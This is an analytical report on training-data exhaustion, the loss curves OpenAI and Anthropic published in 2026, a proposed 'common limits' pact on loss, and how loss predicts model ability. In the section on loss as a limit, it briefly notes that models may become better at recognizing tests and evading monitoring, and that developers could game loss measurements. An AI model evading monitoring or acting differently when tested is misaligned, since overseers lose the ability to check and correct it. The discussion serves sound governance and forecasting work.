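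Projecting training compute forward gives a similar date. Villalobos and colleagues expected the stock of text to run out when a compute-optimal training run reached 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites *New York Times* figures of nearly 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If all of that had gone into compute-optimal pretraining, the model would have needed 50 to 60 trillion tokens. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has in recent years, training runs would reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP around the start of 2029.

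### How much repetition helps

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens relies on repetition to stretch the stock by a factor of two to five. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain the formula that Muennighoff and colleagues used for the value of repeated text:

effective tokens = U × [1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))].

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes through them, and R* is a fitted constant. The first extra pass is worth almost as much as new text, and each later pass is worth less. Together, the extra passes are never worth more than R* times the original text.

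Newer experiments suggest that large models gain much less from repetition. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters and found that R* falls as models grow. Their fitted formula implies that, at 20 tokens per parameter, repetition can multiply the value of the text by at most 5 for a model with 600 million parameters, 3 for 3 billion, 1.6 for 70 billion and 1.1 for 3 trillion. The last figure is very uncertain, because a model that size is 5,000 times larger than any they trained. But a compute-optimal model that used the whole stock would be larger still, so the 2024 estimate may overstate how much repetition helps.

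Too many passes can also make a model worse, because it starts to memorize its training text. Lovelace and colleagues found that this happens sooner when a model is large relative to its supply of text. In one test with 500 million unique tokens and fixed compute, they used their formula to choose a model with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, which reached a perplexity of 17.7. Using the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, with a worse perplexity of 19.3.

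Better training methods can reduce the amount of text a model needs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how low the loss could go with only 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. They used weight decay, which discourages large parameter values, at up to about 30 times the usual strength, and combined the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result. Their projections suggest that the saving persists with more text, but frontier training sets are more than 100,000 times larger than the one they used.

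### Synthetic text and reinforcement learning

In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought AI-generated text had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. Developers have since used such text on a large scale. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models, describes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining. Four of the models trained on the same collection of 22 trillion tokens.

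But rewriting existing text may have limited value. Qin and colleagues had a model with 1.7 billion parameters paraphrase web documents as tables, lists of questions and other formats. Training on the paraphrases helped the smallest models more than repeating the original documents did. Extrapolating the fitted scaling law to models with 7 billion parameters or more and plentiful text gives almost no benefit from paraphrasing. The result may not apply to text from a stronger model, which can add knowledge that the original documents lack.

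Developers have also reduced their need for text by moving compute to reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models had until recently used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. With a tenth of the compute, a compute-optimal model needs about a third as much text.

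This change makes it harder to tell whether data was already limiting developers. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and some observers took this as a sign that pretraining had reached its limits. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* instead attributes the pause to a shortage of chips and the cheaper gains from reasoning. In that article, Josh You of Epoch AI expected the next pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP in 2027. The figure for GPT-6 Astra suggests that growth in training compute has resumed, though some of it may have gone into reinforcement learning.

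### Whether data will limit progress

Will Depue argues in *A Stargate for Data* (July 2026) that AI developers are running short of public text and of hard tasks for reinforcement learning. More efficient training would not fully solve this, because much useful knowledge, such as how a company does its work, has never been published. He estimates that developers already spend about $7 billion a year on outside data suppliers and expects total data spending to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030. 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese trade-press article, reports that AI companies are also buying used books in orders of up to a million copies. The shortage is worse in some languages. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content.

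The case against a hard limit is that developers can pay for new data or use more compute to learn from what they have, so a shortage of text would make progress more expensive without stopping it. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant (2026) includes the price of data in the decision about how to train a model, and finds that as data becomes more expensive, developers should use smaller datasets and make more passes over them.

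The exhaustion date depends heavily on whether the improvements continue. The table shows how far several changes would move that date if demand for text grows 2.4-fold a year.

| Change | Effect on supply or demand | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|
| The saving found by Kim and colleagues works at full scale | 5.2 times less text needed | 1.9 years later |
| Reinforcement learning replaces nine tenths of pretraining compute | 3.2 times less text needed | 1.3 years later |
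| Developers overtrain fivefold | 2.2 times more text needed | 0.9 years earlier |
| Repetition turns out not to help large models | 2 to 5 times less text available | 0.8 to 1.8 years earlier |

Each improvement in the table would, on its own, delay the date by less than two years. To avoid the limit permanently, developers would have to become 2.4 times as efficient in their use of text every year. Villalobos and colleagues thought this was possible, because overall algorithmic progress was cutting the compute needed for a given performance by about 2.5× a year. But they did not know how much of that progress came from needing less text.

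## The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

Until late 2026, people outside the leading AI companies had to guess how fast the loss of frontier models was falling. On November 22, 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures for 13 base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. He acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's curve. Both wanted a metric that companies could use to slow AI development together, but they disagreed about how well loss would work as one.

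### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own source code. The code has never been public, so a model can't get a low loss by memorizing it from the web. In a conversation excerpted in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff described the codebase as their best held-out test and mentioned a joke that a model is its "monorepo loss", meaning its loss on the single repository that holds the code.

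The table combines values from a German summary of Pachocki's essay (KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, 2026) and a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply (oaoage's *Anthropic の研究*, 2026). The last column gives the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level.

| Model | Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity | Associated abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
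| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning in writing |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 2.47 | |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 2.40 | |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | New results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown, but expected to be transformative |

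GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 gives a perplexity of e^0.99, or 2.69, and the newer model's loss of 0.76 gives 2.14. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct next token was 37% for GPT-3.5 and 47% for the newer model. At a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, that mean is about one half, and each token carries about one bit of surprise on average.

All of these losses are far below 1.69, the irreducible loss that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated, because source code is much more repetitive than ordinary web text and is tokenized differently. These differences also mean that nobody can put OpenAI's numbers into the Chinchilla formula. The Direct Approach requires a loss within about 0.0045 nats of the entropy of the text, and the entropy of OpenAI's code is unknown.

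Pachocki's forecast is less formal. Soon after OpenAI's staff switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing mathematical problems appeared one after another in a thread on the company's messaging system. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, based on the pattern so far, but does not know what they will be and says developers may not be testing for them today. He seems to use "transformative" more loosely than Karnofsky did, without reference to the industrial revolution.

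### The break in early 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the losses by release date and estimated from the data where the lines met. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 nats a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

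The difference greatly affects Pachocki's forecast. At the faster rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months and to 0.68 in about six. These declines would take between 2.7 and 3.6 years at the slower rate.

The ratio of seven is less certain than either line suggests. METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. One reason is that loss did not fall steadily before 2026. It dropped by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly changed for almost three years. GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The early slope of 0.022 therefore averages one large drop and a long plateau, and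 because this small number is the ratio's denominator, the ratio is sensitive to which models are in the sample.

The choice of models also reflects what OpenAI decided to release. GPT-4.5, a large model released in February 2025, had a loss of 0.876. Two months later OpenAI released o3, which had a higher loss of about 0.902, because the company was then getting better results from reasoning training than from larger base models. If only GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and the 0.76 model are compared, loss fell by about 0.017 nats a year up to GPT-4.5 and roughly 0.07 a year after it. The decline still speeds up about fourfold, but the change begins a year earlier and is less abrupt. The second line in METR's fit also covers only nine months.

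### Possible causes

OpenAI may have fallen behind on pretraining and then caught up, as gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. It was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, then described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, very close to the break in METR's fit. OpenAI would also have had a lot of computing capacity that it had not yet used for a large pretraining run. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months, so there was time for at least one more increase in scale. gw considered this the default explanation, though not a certain one, and criticized METR for leaving it out.

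The dip in OpenAI's training compute with GPT-5 and the later rise with GPT-6 Astra fit this account, and a rough calculation also supports it. If the effective compute behind OpenAI's base models had grown 15-fold a year since GPT-4 (fivefold from compute and threefold from efficiency), the refitted scaling law implies that the avoidable loss would have fallen by about 83% by November 2026. Total loss would then be below 0.76, unless the floor for this code is above about 0.73. Pachocki expects models to reach 0.68, so he must think the floor is below 0.73. On these assumptions, the rapid fall of 2026 would be a partial return to the long-run trend. However, the exponent in this calculation comes from small models trained on web text, and loss on code may fall more slowly with compute.

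The more consequential possibility is that AI systems now speed up the research itself. They write much of the code at AI companies and can run experiments on training methods, so improvements might arrive faster. METR looked for this effect in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. OpenAI's loss curve alone can't show whether people or AI systems found the improvements. Both explanations could be partly true, since AI systems could have helped OpenAI work through its backlog.

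These two explanations lead to different forecasts. A company can use up a backlog of research and idle chips only once, so if that is the main cause, loss should later fall more slowly again. If AI assistance is the main cause, the fast decline could continue or steepen as the assistants improve.

Some or all of the break could also come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI says it has only a small amount of held-out data. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that this explains the break. OpenAI tested every model on the same sample, so much of the random error should cancel in comparisons between models. The greater danger is that a small sample may be unrepresentative. A few very common patterns can account for much of the average loss, and a model that learned them would improve its score more than its general ability.

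Ord also pointed out that newer models train with more emphasis on code. A larger share of code in the training text would lower the loss on OpenAI's codebase even if the model became no better at predicting other text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of models with public parameters on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses were strongly correlated, and the choice among them made little difference to the results. That makes Ord's explanation less likely, though OpenAI could still have changed its mix of training text more sharply than the developers of open models did.

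A change of tokenizer is a weaker explanation. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per token is equivalent to 0.859 per old token, and the plateau after GPT-4 hides a real improvement. But the switch happened in 2024, so it can affect the ratio between the two slopes, while the tokenizer could explain a break in 2026 only if it changed a second time.

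OpenAI could settle much of this by releasing more data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asked for the same losses plotted against training compute, which is probably the most useful single addition. If the points fell on a smooth curve, larger training runs would explain the break. If the 2026 models had a much lower loss than their compute predicts, better methods or data must have contributed. The following tests would help answer the remaining questions.

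| Explanation | Useful data | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Unused compute | Loss plotted against training compute | A smooth curve with no break |
| Delayed research | Small models trained with OpenAI's methods from each quarter since 2023 | Steady gains in efficiency before 2026 that the released models did not yet use |
| AI-assisted research | The same small models, with a record of how researchers found each improvement | Faster gains in efficiency during 2026, mostly from work that AI systems did |
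| Change of tokenizer | Loss in bits per byte | A much smaller break |
| More training on code | Loss on recent web text and scientific papers | Little or no break on those texts |
| Small test set | Loss on several separate samples of code | A break in some samples and not in others |

Training small models with old and new methods would distinguish delayed research from faster research, which plots of released models cannot do, and it costs much less than a frontier run. However, Gundlach and colleagues found that some older innovations save much more compute at large scale than at small scale, so tests on small models could understate the gains from new methods.

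### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's record provides a partial check, because a backlog at OpenAI should not affect another company's models. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was nearly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. This suggests that OpenAI's break combines a recovery from its own plateau with a milder acceleration at both companies. The milder acceleration could have several causes, including larger chip clusters becoming available to both companies at about the same time.

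Only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own code, and one codebase may be easier to predict than the other. The tokenizers also differ. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total surprise of 90 nats. If the first model's tokenizer divides the file into 100 tokens and the second's divides it into 130, their losses are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second model would already seem to be in the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities. The slopes also differ, because if both models improve by 10 nats on the file, the first loss falls by 0.10 and the second by only 0.08. A forecaster can therefore compare when the curves bend and by what ratio they steepen,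 but not their levels or their yearly falls in nats.

Measuring in bits per byte would correct for the different tokenizers, and several OpenAI employees replied to Davidmanheim that this adjustment was not hard. But the test data would still differ. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for all the leading companies. The third party would have to keep it secret, or replace it often, so that no company could train on it.

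### Loss as a limit on development

Pachocki published the data to support a proposal for "common limits". Developers would agree on a level of loss, together with other measurements, and commit not to go beyond it until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. They would then agree on the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to current monitoring, which relies on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He expects current methods of checking models' behaviour to become less reliable as loss falls, and models to become better at recognizing when they are being tested. Davidmanheim reports that OpenAI employees said the idea of common limits was not yet a specific proposal.

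One advantage of loss for this purpose is that OpenAI has used the same kind of loss measurement for years, whereas models soon reach the top score on most benchmarks. Loss also reflects better algorithms, so a limit on loss would stop developers at the same point however efficient their methods were. Under a limit on training compute, models could keep improving as developers found more efficient methods. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, preferred loss to compute for this reason.

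The proposal works only if loss predicts ability well enough to show where the dangers begin. In OpenAI's record, Pachocki connects a loss with new abilities at only a few points, and he made those connections after the models existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a prediction made in advance, but it doesn't specify a testable ability.

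Combined measures of ability also show no break at the time of the sudden drop in loss. Techkoll reports this for both the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale for results on many benchmarks, and METR's own index. In a METR note of December 5, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich hypothesized that models also differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, and that this can raise scores while loss stays flat.

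Pachocki himself named four weaknesses. Losses are hard to compare across companies. A model's loss doesn't indicate which tasks it can do. Training after pretraining can greatly increase ability without changing the base model's loss. And nobody knows how low loss can go.

Larsen and colleagues from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, were not very concerned about the second and fourth problems. Those problems make it hard to choose the right moment for a limit, and the forecasters think AI companies should slow down now in any case. But the unknown floor also affects how much progress a given limit would allow, because near the floor a small reduction in loss requires a very large increase in effective compute. The table applies the refitted scaling law's exponent to OpenAI's losses for several possible floors.

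| Assumed floor (nats per token) | Effective compute to go from 0.91 to 0.76 | Effective compute to go from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5× | 2.5× |
| 0.50 | 13× | 6× |
| 0.60 | 41× | 25× |
| 0.65 | 130× | 290× |

Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would be a modest step that developers could take within months if the floor were 0.30. If the floor were 0.65, it would require more progress than was made between GPT-4 and the 0.76 model. A limit at 0.69 could therefore allow very different amounts of development, and no one could tell how much from the loss alone.

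### Gaming and the shift to reinforcement learning

Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also shares the aim of preventing AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. But he objects to using loss as a limit. According to oaoage, one objection is that developers can change the loss by how they set up training or format the test.

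Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Because it gives zero probability to every token containing a Z, its loss is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that immediately, but a developer could use a subtler distortion. If it made its model give a probability of one in a billion to certain tokens, and these made up one token in 400 of the test text, the measured loss would rise by about 0.05 nats. That is equivalent to about four months of progress at the pace of 2026, and further training could quickly remove the distortion.

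To catch this, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. Larsen and colleagues expect this to expose the worst cases. They are less sure about choices a company could defend on other grounds, such as an unusual tokenizer or a training objective other than predicting the next token. Davidmanheim accepted that deliberately sabotaging the loss would be easy, but thought a base model's loss was still harder to game than most alternatives.

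Kaplan also objects that loss misses most of what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, for example, have nearly the same loss but very different abilities. Kaplan adds that a limit on loss would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to improve a model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise mentions that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems. Instead of loss alone, Kaplan wants companies to share several measures, including overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

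Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. The sample was 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss, adjusted for the tokenizer. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at constant loss was 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

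If the result carries over to the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most halve the pace of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies would move researchers and compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It might also be larger, because developers can train open models on the outputs of stronger closed models, so some of the gain at constant loss may have come from closed models whose loss kept falling. If the limit stopped those closed models from improving, open models would lose this source of gains. Ivanov was unsure that the estimate would apply to closed models, especially once a limit had left post-training as the main way to improve.

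Larsen and colleagues consider it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI system that outperforms the best human AI researchers. That system could probably build more capable ones despite the limit on loss. They conclude that a lasting slowdown would require restricting more than loss.

### Unused algorithmic gains

A limit on loss would stop developers from training better base models, but Lorica notes that they could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting stock of unused improvements an overhang. If a company then broke the agreement, or the companies relaxed it, progress could jump close to where it would have been without the limit. Someone could also steal the methods and use them elsewhere.

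At the growth rates assumed earlier for compute and efficiency, two years of progress remove 62% of the avoidable loss. After a two-year limit, a developer could make that whole improvement in a single training run instead of over several generations of models. Safety researchers would have had two more years to prepare, but no experience with the models in between.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, considered this a reason to prefer limits on compute or delays before companies use new models. Larsen and colleagues also rank some other proposals above a limit on loss, but point out that nearly all ways of slowing AI create an overhang. Limits on research compute, for instance, leave companies with chips they can later switch back to research. They think an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. They add that the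 overhang may never be released if the limit lasts or developers lift it gradually.

They therefore favour even the simplest form of Pachocki's proposal, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance. His essay does not say who that would be. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms, so that fewer unused gains could build up.

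## What prediction loss says about ability at tasks

Forecasts from loss and limits on loss both depend on how well loss indicates what a model can do. Researchers can often predict a base model's test scores from its loss or training compute. Post-training weakens the link between loss and ability because it can greatly raise a model's scores without changing the base model's loss.

### Predicting the test scores of base models

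Models that predict text better generally do better on tests. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang and colleagues compared about 30 public models on twelve benchmarks. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress text related to the tests, such as code for the programming tests. Average scores rose almost in a straight line as that number fell. This relation describes existing models, so forecasting a future model's score also requires predicting its loss.

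The usual method has two stages:

1. Train a series of small models and fit a scaling law that gives loss as a function of compute.
2. Fit a curve to the same models that gives test score as a function of loss.

The forecaster then uses the scaling law to predict the future model's loss from its compute, and puts that loss into the curve. Meta's Llama 3 team used a version of this method, with the average loss on the correct test answers instead of the overall loss.

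Errors in the two stages can add up. Suppose the score follows the curve 1/(1 + e^(10(L − L₀))), where L is the loss and L₀ is the loss at which the model gets half the questions right. Near that point, each reduction of 0.01 nats raises the score by about 2.5 percentage points. If the scaling law gives a loss that is 0.02 nats too low, the predicted score will be 5 points too high. If the estimate of L₀ is also 0.02 nats too high, the error grows to about 10 points.

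Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out the loss and fitted scores directly to compute:

−log Q = A/C^α.

Q is the share of correct answers, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues rescaled Q so that guessing scores zero. As compute grows, the formula's predicted score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches 100%. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q, a score of 6% becomes 25%, then 50%, 71% and 84%. The formula resembles the scaling law for loss but has no irreducible term, so a forecaster who uses it doesn't need to know the entropy of text. They left the term out because they assume that a model with unlimited compute could answer every question, but mislabelled questions can keep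 real scores below 100%.

The team trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on web text, code and mathematics. They fitted the formula to training runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across twelve benchmarks, the predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points, or 4.7% of the actual score. The largest error, 5.6 points, was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

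A separate comparison included the two-stage method.

| Method | Average relative error on larger models | Fit to smaller models (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct formula | 2.0% | 0.986 |
| Direct formula with more constants | 2.7% | 0.993 |
| Two-stage, straight line from loss to score | 6.7% | 0.943 |
| Two-stage, S-shaped curve from loss to score | 6.4% | 0.974 |

(The direct formula's 2.0% here and its 4.7% above are averages from different comparisons, and only the 2.0% is comparable with the two-stage errors.)

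Krajewski and colleagues blame compounding errors for the two-stage method's worse results. They point to a set of school science questions on which an S-shaped two-stage curve fitted the small models better than the more flexible direct formula did, but predicted the larger ones worse. On average, however, the two-stage curves also fitted the small models worse, so part of their disadvantage may come from a poor choice of curve.

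Loss explained more than 95% of the variation in accuracy in this experiment, but the models shared one design and one mixture of training text. When the team trained another series of models on C4, a collection of web text, scores on eight tasks still followed the formula, while scores in code and mathematics stayed at chance. A model's loss on web text can thus keep falling without any progress in a skill that its training text doesn't teach.

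The predictions also didn't extrapolate far. The largest run used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 25,000 times less than the figure reported for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has extrapolated further, predicting GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. Larger models still did worse than smaller ones on some individual problems. The Direct Approach has to extrapolate much further, because its central requirement with the refitted constants is nearly 500 million times the compute that trained Chinchilla.

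### Why a more accurate model can have a higher loss

Loss depends on a model's confidence as well as on whether its answers are right. Suppose a model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 70%. Its average loss is 0.53 nats. A newer model answers 85% correctly but always gives its chosen answer a probability of 99%. Its average loss is higher, at 0.70 nats, even though it is more accurate, because each wrong answer has a loss of 4.6 nats. At that level of confidence, it would need to answer about 89% correctly to match the older model's loss.

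*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a preprint of January 2026, analyses this problem in general. A new model that is more confident than an old one has lower perplexity only if it is also sufficiently more accurate. The model with the lower perplexity can therefore be the less accurate one. This problem matters most when two models have similar losses. It is much less likely to reverse a comparison between models several generations apart, such as GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's recent models.

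### Whether abilities appear suddenly

On some tests, models score close to zero until they reach a certain size, and beyond that size scores rise quickly. Researchers call abilities that appear this way emergent. They would be a serious problem for forecasters, because the loss falls smoothly and doesn't indicate where scores will jump.

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jump can come from how a test awards points. Many tests give credit only when the whole answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets an answer of n tokens right with probability p^n. The table shows how the score then depends on the answer's length.

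| Probability of each correct token | Surprise per token (nats) | Score, 10-token answers | Score, 30-token answers | Score, 100-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% | 0.1% | 0.00000002% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% | 4% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% | 74% | 37% |

The model improves steadily at single tokens, but its score on long answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A test that gave partial credit would show the improvement much earlier.

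Du and colleagues replied in 2024 that some jumps are real. They found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even under finer scoring. If they are right, loss is still the right quantity to watch, but each task has its own threshold, and researchers can locate it only after some models have crossed it.

Forecasters could handle the jumps that Schaeffer and colleagues describe by tracking the probability of a correct answer, which changes before the score does. That would not help with a true threshold. The available methods mostly avoid this problem by starting with models that are already past the threshold. One version of the two-stage method fits its second curve only to models that already have the ability. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, and could extrapolate reliably only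 above a minimum amount of compute that varied by task. These methods are therefore better at predicting how an existing ability will improve than when a new one will appear, but a forecast of transformative AI requires predicting when new abilities will appear.

Even when improvement is smooth, its timing can be hard to predict. In the table, the score on 100-token answers rises from 0.6% to 37% as surprise falls by 0.04 nats per token. People who use AI for long pieces of work care about the whole result, so this jump matters to them whatever its cause.

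### What post-trained models can reach with a given amount of compute

Most people use models that have gone through post-training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the scores such models can reach for a given amount of pretraining compute. They collected results for about 5,000 open models and tested about 2,400 more, released between April 2024 and March 2026.

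Models with the same pretraining compute can have very different scores, because developers use different post-training methods. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated, at each level of compute, the score that 98% of models do not exceed. They call this the capability boundary and describe it with an S-shaped curve:

boundary = y₀ + L/(1 + e^(−(a + bz))),

where z is the base-10 logarithm of compute and the other letters are fitted constants (L here is the height of the curve, not the loss). They also checked whether a boundary from one period still held for models released in the next.

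| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Some early rise |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 56% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | Rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Stable |
| GPQA | PhD-level science | 42% | Stable |

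The checks used four periods, the last ending in March 2025. On the four stable benchmarks, the share of new models below the old boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Because the boundary should leave only 2% of models above it, an error of 2 points can mean twice as many as expected. Over all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a constant score that ignored compute. The team checked only levels of compute that occurred in both periods, so the results support using the boundary for new models at familiar levels of compute but do not test predictions at much higher levels.

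The boundary rose far more in mathematics than in the other subjects. For models with 13 billion parameters, it rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 over the period of the data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Part of both increases probably came from longer pretraining, since the comparison holds only model size constant. Leaked test questions could also have raised the mathematics scores. Zhang and colleagues looked for leakage on a different test, the AIME 2025 mathematics exam, by checking whether models released after the exam did better on it than their scores on older problems would suggest. The difference was small and not statistically significant. Because all the models were newer than the older problems, this check could miss leaks that affected every model.

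Base models already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. Post-training seems to add little knowledge but to make models much better at using what they know. Forecasts from pretraining loss or compute should therefore work better for tests of knowledge than for tests of reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues also found that larger base models often score lower than smaller ones, while the boundary for post-trained models nearly always rises with compute. They conclude that compute predicts a model's potential better than it predicts the raw score of a base model. The boundary's steady rise is partly a result of the method, because the top scores among many models form a smoother curve than individual scores.

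Compute may also be a better guide to general ability than to particular strengths. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues fit "observational scaling laws" to public models from many developers instead of training new ones. They found that a few underlying factors explained most of the differences in scores across benchmarks. In the newer data, three factors explained about 95% of the variation, but only the largest clearly increased with compute.

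### Different abilities at the same loss

The leading companies' own figures show how far ability and loss can diverge. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the scores Kaplan gave for several models on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Loss of base model (nats per token) | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
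| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Epoch AI's public index gives o1 and o3 similar scores, 142.7 and 147.1, so the results do not depend much on Anthropic's version. Unlike GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are reasoning models. At the same loss, o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, which is more than a year of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. The gain is smaller across Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which score 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss.

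A lower loss still seems to help. GPT-4.5, which does not reason at length, scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and its loss is 0.028 nats lower. A straight line fitted to these two models' scores and losses would predict a loss of about 0.84 for o3, but its actual loss was 0.902. Ranking the models by loss would also put GPT-4.5 ahead of o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher.

The loss does not reflect these gains because it measures how well a model predicts each token of a fixed text, not whether the model could solve a problem after working on it. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki acknowledges that writing out a chain of reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity.

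Extra computation when answering can raise a base model's score too. Krajewski and colleagues let their models try programming problems several times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed. For a given model, −log Q fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts, and it fell faster for models with more training compute. A test score therefore depends on how much text a model is allowed to produce, which the loss does not reflect.

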